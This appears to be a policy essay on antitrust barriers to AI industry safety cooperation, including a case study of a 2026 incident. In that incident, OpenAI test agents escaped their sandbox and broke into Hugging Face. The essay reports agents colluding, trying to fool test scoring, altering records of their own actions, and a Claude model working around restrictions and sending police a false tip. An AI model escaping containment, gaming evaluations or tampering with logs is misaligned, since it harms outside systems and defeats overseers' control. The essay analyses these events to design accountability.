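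On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in northern California. *Buist v. Anthropic* alleges that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, so that subscribers get less for their money. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs want to represent subscribers nationwide and are asking for triple damages and an injunction.

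The complaint, which contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses, treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). It also uses the exchange about a waiver as evidence of intent, arguing that Amodei's request shows the companies saw the legal risk and Altman's answer shows they went ahead anyway. If courts accepted that reasoning, companies would learn not to ask whether their plans are legal.

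The plaintiffs still need to show that the companies promised one another to slow down, and that subscribers received worse models as a result. Agreeing in public that slower progress would be wise is not such a promise, and neither is working on a standards body. The companies' requests to government are probably lawful, since the law protects petitioning, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to them. The press has reported no ruling so far, so the allegations remain untested.

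A weak suit can still affect how an association behaves. If the judge lets it proceed, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents about the companies' talks, possibly including plans for the Standards Authority. A disciplinary decision would also be much easier to prove than the agreement alleged in *Buist*, because the association would have a signed contract, minutes and a record of who voted for the penalty. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise against having any penalties, which would lower the association's legal risk but leave it unable to discipline its members.

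The government has shown little sympathy for the companies. In September, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. "Moat" is business slang for anything that keeps competitors away from an established firm.

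The suspicion is reasonable, since the companies already ahead would gain most from a pause, but it applies more to a slowdown than to a testing rule. Ferguson also does not oppose all guidance on cooperation. Felstead notes that Ferguson voted in 2024 against withdrawing the government's guidelines on collaboration among competitors.

Independent experts were also skeptical of an exemption. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked unnamed antitrust specialists how the law should treat competitors that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures. Another preferred government regulation in advance, arguing that developers' incentives had already proved unreliable. At least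 one would accept an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination. The Chamber is a business lobby and does not say how many people answered, so the responses are better evidence of which arguments specialists find persuasive than of how opinion divides.

One panelist objected even to the idea that judges could weigh safety against lost competition. Citing *Professional Engineers*, this panelist argued that the agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh the two, and that considering safety in antitrust cases would soon lead to considering other social goals. This objection is serious when applied to approving a slowdown through guidance alone, but weaker against a testing standard, which an agency can approve for ordinary competitive reasons.

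### Routes to legal protection

The quickest help would come from the Justice Department and the FTC. The guidelines they withdrew in December 2024 described "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to harm competition, and new guidelines could do the same for AI safety work. An association could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the association's proposed rules.

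Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* objects that such reviews often take months, which is too slow for researchers at two companies who have just found the same flaw. The delay matters less for a disciplinary code, which an association can write long before it needs to use it. The article's other objection is harder to answer. Guidance from federal enforcers does not stop private plaintiffs or claims under state law, so a favorable letter would not have prevented *Buist*.

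Congress has already reduced the antitrust risk of some cooperation. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government pay actual instead of triple damages. In the earlier example of a wrongly delayed model, that would cut damages from $450 million to $150 million. Felstead points out that the act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not cover a pause.

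A 2004 amendment gave similar protection to bodies that develop voluntary standards, including when they check whether products comply. To qualify, a body needs an open process, a balance of interests, fair procedure, an appeal and decisions by consensus. A Standards Authority that three companies control would struggle to show openness and balance. The amendment doesn't protect the companies that take part in the standards body, so a developer that voted to punish a competitor could still owe triple damages. The conditions are still a good design guide, and an association that met them would also be in a stronger position under *Silver* and *Allied Tube*.

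A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which Thomas suggests, would protect the companies themselves. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work, and federal officials must supervise the meetings. The government used such an agreement in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. If the approved agreement included penalties for skipped tests, there would be a good argument that imposing them was protected too. But the president would have to support the agreement, and this administration has described a request for antitrust relief as an attempt to keep out competitors.

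New legislation would give the firmest protection. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026. On 23 July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would let companies share information about six kinds of risk, including stolen models, biological and cyber weapons, and AI that people can no longer oversee or shut down. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model's development or release if they first told the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

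As a safeguard, the bill would make a company that relied on the exemption prove that it acted in good faith and for no other substantial purpose. The attorney general could still get an injunction by showing that the companies' plan was likely to increase the risks overall. A similar measure that Representative Bob Latta proposed in June, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have given companies less certainty, because the attorney general or the FTC could have removed the protection by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or being unreasonably anticompetitive.

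Google supports the Senate bill, as do several AI safety groups and the conservative Heritage Foundation. The Just Security article makes the most detailed case for the bill, comparing it with a 2015 law that let companies share information about cyberattacks. Congress passed that law only 20 months after the agencies issued favorable guidance, because the guidance left too much doubt. The article discloses that its authors' institute advised the bill's sponsors.

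The bill would protect an agreed slowdown, the arrangement most likely to be illegal now, but it does not mention penalties for a member that breaks the agreement. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) describes boycotts as prohibited, but the bill's sentence about boycotts limits only the exchange of information, not agreements to delay. A company's lawyers could argue that permission to make an agreement includes permission to enforce it, and an expelled member's lawyers would argue the opposite. Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence that protects penalties if members accepted them in advance and an independent panel imposed them after a fair hearing. The 1986 act on medical peer review offers a model.

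### Europe

An American exemption would not protect the companies in the European Union, where they also sell their models. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements and association decisions that restrict competition, including by limiting "technical development". The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. Companies can defend an agreement by showing that it brings benefits that consumers share, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place.

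European courts have been fairly open to private discipline that serves a legitimate purpose. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), two long-distance swimmers challenged their suspensions for doping. The EU's highest court held that competition law applied to the anti-doping rules and their penalties, but upheld both because the swimmers had not shown that either went beyond what fair sport required. Similar reasoning could justify a proportionate penalty for skipping a safety test. It probably would not justify an agreement to slow AI development, because the court ruled in 2023, in the Super League case among others, that this reasoning does not save an agreement whose object is to restrict competition.

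Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard will not normally restrict competition if anyone can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, access to the standard is fair, and nobody has to comply. An association that punishes members for ignoring its standard fails the last condition. That does not make the punishment illegal, but the association would have to show why a voluntary standard would not be enough. The best evidence would be a record of developers promising to test their models and then not doing so.

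## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a long task by itself.) Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in. OpenAI admitted what had happened, and detailed accounts appeared within weeks, so the incident is a good case for examining what an industry association could have done. The Standards Authority did not exist yet, but OpenAI belonged to the Frontier Model Forum.

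### What the agents did and what OpenAI knew

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which drove most of the intrusion, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI ran the tests in an environment designed to keep the agents off the internet, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. But the agents got onto the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and they copied four private code repositories.

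The evaluation group METR investigated the break-in with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI thought the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, but according to METR, they could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it.

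OpenAI had several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of a piece of OpenAI's internal software. The responders shut the software down and made repairs. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, a day before the agents escaped again.

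Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were behind the intrusion, and it publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

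Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) adds that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site as early as May. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting its agents' use of those accounts with the July attack. The lack of a connection would not be very reassuring, since it would mean that separate groups of agents misused the same company's site.

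### Who imposed a cost

Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor any other AI developer is known to have fined, suspended or censured OpenAI. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026), but its chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration after the two companies had compared their findings.

OpenAI imposed the most serious known consequences on itself. On 25 July it stopped training and running the research model. In August it delayed its next major model, Astra, and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began rewriting its safety rules. Another research model then gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation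 of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the *New York Times*.

In its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI describes its new rules. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and a model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use or public release.

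State governments applied the outside pressure. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California's did the same at the end of September. California sued on 16 November. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Boone's (2026) *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* reports that the state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices the state objects to. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

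On 12 November a group of nonprofits that includes Public Citizen sued OpenAI and four other developers to block further work on the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings about AI.

The most damaging evidence about OpenAI's motive came from two of its employees. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* report, says that they had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no extra security followed. If they are right, OpenAI gained time by monitoring less, and an association's penalty would have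 to outweigh that kind of gain.

### A hypothetical charge

Suppose, purely as a hypothetical, that the Standards Authority had opened in the spring of 2026 with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as members, and that its staff wanted to bring a case against OpenAI. They would need to name the rule it broke, and the existing promises fit badly:

- The 2023 White House commitments ask companies to test their models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI was doing exactly that when the agents escaped.
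- In October 2025 OpenAI made concessions to California in return for permission to restructure. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says they ensure that "safety will be prioritized", which is too vague to support a charge.
- The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities dates from the autumn, after the break-in.

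OpenAI's own safety frameworks come closer. On 28 May 2026, two days after its staff saw agents using the internet without permission, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices match California and European Union requirements. It works alongside the older Preparedness Framework. Under the 2025 version of that framework, a model with "High" dangerous capabilities needs strong safeguards before release, but only a "Critical" one also needs them during development.

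The Authority would therefore have to prove that the research model had reached the Critical level by July. It would have a decent argument, since the model had found previously unknown software flaws and helped break into a real company. But OpenAI classifies its own models, so its lawyers could answer that nobody had yet classified this one as Critical. A company should not be able to avoid a duty by being slow to classify a model.

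A simple, factual rule would be more useful. It might require a member testing a model's hacking ability to stop the test if an agent reaches the internet without permission, and to tell the association within 72 hours. OpenAI's own dates would then be strong evidence of a violation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. A report by 29 May would have reached the other members six weeks before the main attack. They might have ignored it, but they would have had time to check their own systems.

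OpenAI could reply that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know what other employees knew. Its technical report says these leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication in early July. The rule should therefore treat what any employee sees as known to the company. Otherwise a member with poor internal communication would be less likely to be punished than one whose staff pass warnings on.

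### Getting the evidence

A skipped safety test usually has no victim to complain, but this break-in had one. Hugging Face detected the attack and published a technical account on 29 July. A panel could learn from that account what the agents did, but not why OpenAI let the tests continue, because OpenAI held the emails and the on-call staff's notes.

METR's investigation did not cover those decisions either. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The warnings in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. METR could therefore say a good deal about what the agents did but very little about the managers' conduct, which a disciplinary panel would mostly be judging.

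OpenAI could also remove anything non-public from the report, though METR says the company removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyze the data. It admits that it wanted to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this "impacted judgment calls" about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. An association shouldn't base a penalty entirely on the work of investigators whom the accused company can choose not to invite again.

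Outside assessors have since gained much better access. Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Arrangement | Assessors | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research | Six days on site, within dates OpenAI set | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
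| Anthropic, from October | Six METR staff | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI, from November | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Within a scope agreed with each | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic compares METR's six staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but its assessors depend on an agreement with the company, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners. An association could make the assessors' position more secure by requiring every member to host them and giving them the right to report suspected breaches directly to its investigators. It would also need to watch for conflicts of interest. METR now works inside two of the three founding companies, and METR's founder,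 Beth Barnes, was a candidate to advise the Authority.

Employees might know more than any visitor, but they have reasons to keep quiet. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes three people who say OpenAI dismissed them around the start of October for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Whoever is right, a colleague with evidence of a breach may hesitate to share it. Members could agree in advance not to punish anyone who takes evidence to the association in confidence.

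California had subpoena power and still accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation, according to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. An association would have only a contract, so the contract should make refusing to hand over evidence a breach, with a penalty as large as the one for the suspected offense. Otherwise a guilty member could get a smaller penalty by refusing.

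The panel would have to settle disputes, including how OpenAI learned of the activity. OpenAI said in its first public statement that its own security team had discovered it. California says in its complaint that OpenAI, by its own account, learned it had lost control only after hearing from Hugging Face. The August report describes an internal alert on 19 July, followed by an exchange with Hugging Face that connected the two investigations. These accounts may be compatible, but how much credit OpenAI deserves for catching its own agents depends on which is closest to the truth.

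### Judges with incidents of their own

Google and Anthropic, which would be the other members in the hypothetical case, have both disclosed incidents in which their models escaped a test environment and attacked outside systems, and Meta has too. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

Anthropic would be in a particularly awkward position. On 9 October it reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one July case, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. *Fortune*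 and *The Business Times* covered the case, including the police's complaint that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

An Anthropic executive on the panel might fear facing the same penalty next, or hope to win OpenAI's customers, and outsiders could not tell which motive decided the vote. Judges from outside the industry would remove most of this problem.

They would still have to answer OpenAI's complaint that others did the same. The best answer would be to require every member to disclose its incidents by a fixed date and then judge them all by the same criteria, such as the harm to outsiders, the warnings the company had received and the speed of its disclosure. OpenAI would do badly on harm and warnings but fairly well on disclosure, since it went public a day after it found that its agents were connected to the attack. If Anthropic's incidents were as minor as it says,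 a lighter penalty for Anthropic would then be consistent rather than a favor to a competitor.

### A penalty that arrives in time

Expelling OpenAI would be a poor sanction, because the association would lose access to the company that most needed watching. A better sanction would stop OpenAI from running hacking tests, or training related models, until an outside inspector confirmed that it could contain them. OpenAI would also pay for the investigation and for Hugging Face's losses, and the association would publish its finding. This pause would apply to one company and end once it passed a safety check, so it would be easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement among companies to slow down.

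OpenAI imposed something similar on itself in July and August, but it also decided when it was ready to resume. Its August pause was supposed to last two weeks. Less than three weeks after that period ended, it had to pause again because another research model had reached the internet. An outside inspector might also have missed the weakness, but would have been under less pressure to release the next model.

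A full hearing would take too long to protect anybody. Suppose the investigation took 37 days, as OpenAI's own did from 20 July to 26 August. If OpenAI then had 30 days to answer the charge, the hearing and decision took two weeks, and an appeal took 30 days, the process would last 111 days and end on 8 November. California took 118 days from OpenAI's public admission just to file its suit.

During those 111 days, OpenAI released one Astra model and abandoned a second, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A final order would have come two models late. The association would therefore have to order a temporary stop within a day or two and hold the hearing afterward. It should also let an outside judge lift the stop quickly, because a mistaken stop could cost a developer more than the eventual penalty.

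### What would deter the shortcut

In the notation of the first section, a rough calculation suggests that the threat of losing membership would have persuaded OpenAI to monitor its tests properly only if p × V > g.

The gain g is the value of the time saved. When OpenAI announced a funding round in March 2026, it said it was taking in about $2 billion a month. Suppose that releasing a model one month earlier raises revenue by 10 percent for six months, and that half of the extra revenue is profit. Then

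g = $2 billion × 0.10 × 6 × 0.5 = $600 million.

To estimate V, suppose an expelled company loses one year of the sales that depend on membership, and that half of that revenue is profit, as before. If the association offers only a label, suppose membership is worth $50 million in prestige and shared research. If government buyers require a certificate, suppose 5 percent of revenue depends on it, or 20 percent if insurers also require it for their business customers. If the law makes membership a condition of selling in the United States, suppose 60 percent of revenue depends on membership.

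The probability of punishment, p, might be 0.1 if weak monitoring comes to light only when something goes badly wrong. With resident assessors it might be 0.5. The last two columns give the expected loss, p × V, which has to exceed $600 million:

| What membership provides | V | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label | $50 million | $5 million | $25 million |
| A certificate that government buyers require | $600 million | $60 million | $300 million |
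| A certificate that government buyers and insurers require | $2.4 billion | $240 million | $1.2 billion |
| Legal permission to sell in the US | $7.2 billion | $720 million | $3.6 billion |

Neither the label nor a certificate that matters only to government buyers comes close to deterring the breach. A certificate that insurers also require deters it if assessors are watching. The legal condition deters it whether or not assessors are watching, though only narrowly if they aren't.

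These figures are guesses, and OpenAI's revenue has probably grown since March. But the result does not depend much on revenue, because V and g both rise in proportion to it, except for the label. The share of sales at stake matters much more. A certificate has to affect more than 10 percent of revenue if p is 0.5, and more than half if p is 0.1.

The legal condition may also be weaker in practice than it looks in the table. A government would hesitate to ban a product that so many people and businesses use. If OpenAI thought there was a one in ten chance that officials would carry out the ban after a guilty verdict, p would fall from 0.5 to 0.05 and the expected loss to $360 million, which is too little.

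Delaying the company's next model is a more believable threat. If each month of delay costs about as much as a month's lead is worth, a delay of k months deters the breach when p × k × g > g, or

k > 1/p.

With p at 0.5, the delay has to be longer than two months. With p at 0.1, it has to be longer than ten. The four extra weeks of testing discussed under Thomas's design would only cancel the gain, and only if punishment were certain. (Customers who leave during a long delay may never come back, so the true cost probably rises faster than this, and a somewhat shorter delay might do.)

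### Leaving, and those who never join

OpenAI could resign instead of accepting a delay. If the association offered only a label, OpenAI would lose some early warnings, its say in setting benchmarks and some credibility by leaving. The credibility might matter more than usual now. OpenAI has promised in a policy statement to build voluntary standards with other laboratories "with or without government support". After California sued, its spokesman said it would keep working with the attorney general on safety standards for the whole industry. Resigning over a penalty would undermine both statements while a court considered whether OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive.

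That pressure will fade. After a year without a serious incident, members who resigned would face much milder consequences, so the founders should sign any contract with real penalties while the break-in is still recent.

OpenAI's departure would also hurt the association, which would lose its authority over one of the best-known AI companies and, if the three founders shared the costs equally, a third of its budget. Google and Anthropic would anticipate this and might settle for a reprimand even if OpenAI never threatened to leave.

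Developers outside the association limit how long a delay the members will accept. Meta and most developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be outside at first. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leaders by some months. Suppose the gap is four. If the association held back one OpenAI model for three months, most of the customers OpenAI lost would probably go to Google or Anthropic. After a six-month delay, an outsider might have a better model than the one OpenAI was waiting to release, and OpenAI would have good reason to leave the association.

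A workable delay therefore has to be longer than 1/p months but shorter than the outsiders' lag. With resident assessors and a four-month lag, a delay between two and four months would work. Without assessors, the delay would have to exceed ten months, and no member would accept that. If the outsiders' lag fell below two months, no delay would work even with assessors.

Large buyers could ease this pressure by requiring the certificate from every supplier, so that an outsider without one could not take those customers from a suspended member. Making the certificate a legal condition of sale would also cover Chinese companies that sell in the United States, though it would do little about models already downloaded. Open models are also useful for safety. Hugging Face was already using its own to contain and reconstruct the attack when OpenAI got in touch.

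### What California can do instead

Developers cannot escape California's frontier AI law, SB 53, by resigning from an association. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain serious incidents to the state. It covers risks from models that a company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's controls. European law may be weaker on internal models. Constantin notes that the EU's rules may not cover the research model that OpenAI blames for the attack.

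But the penalties are small. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. To take back a gain of $600 million, the state would have to prove 600 violations, even if it caught every offender. The reporting duty is also narrow. Most of the incidents it covers involve death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. METR found that agents had tried to alter the records of their own actions, so it is debatable whether OpenAI had to report the incident.

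The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of breaking a commitment it made under the same law. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but did not do so for its latest models.

California brought its November suit under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which allow stronger remedies than SB 53's fines. Making OpenAI give up its profits would still not be enough to deter the next company, because an offender who is caught half the time and then returns the gain profits on average. A court order that changes how OpenAI tests its models would do more, but the case may take years, and OpenAI could win it.

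The state has investigative powers that an association lacks, and it doesn't sell models. An association could write technical rules much faster than the state could and revise them after each incident. SB 53 offers a way to combine these advantages, because it penalizes large developers that don't follow their own published frameworks. If the Standards Authority wrote the 72-hour rule and its members copied it into their frameworks, California could enforce it against them. A member that resigned would still be bound until it changed its framework, and the law would require it to publish and explain the change.
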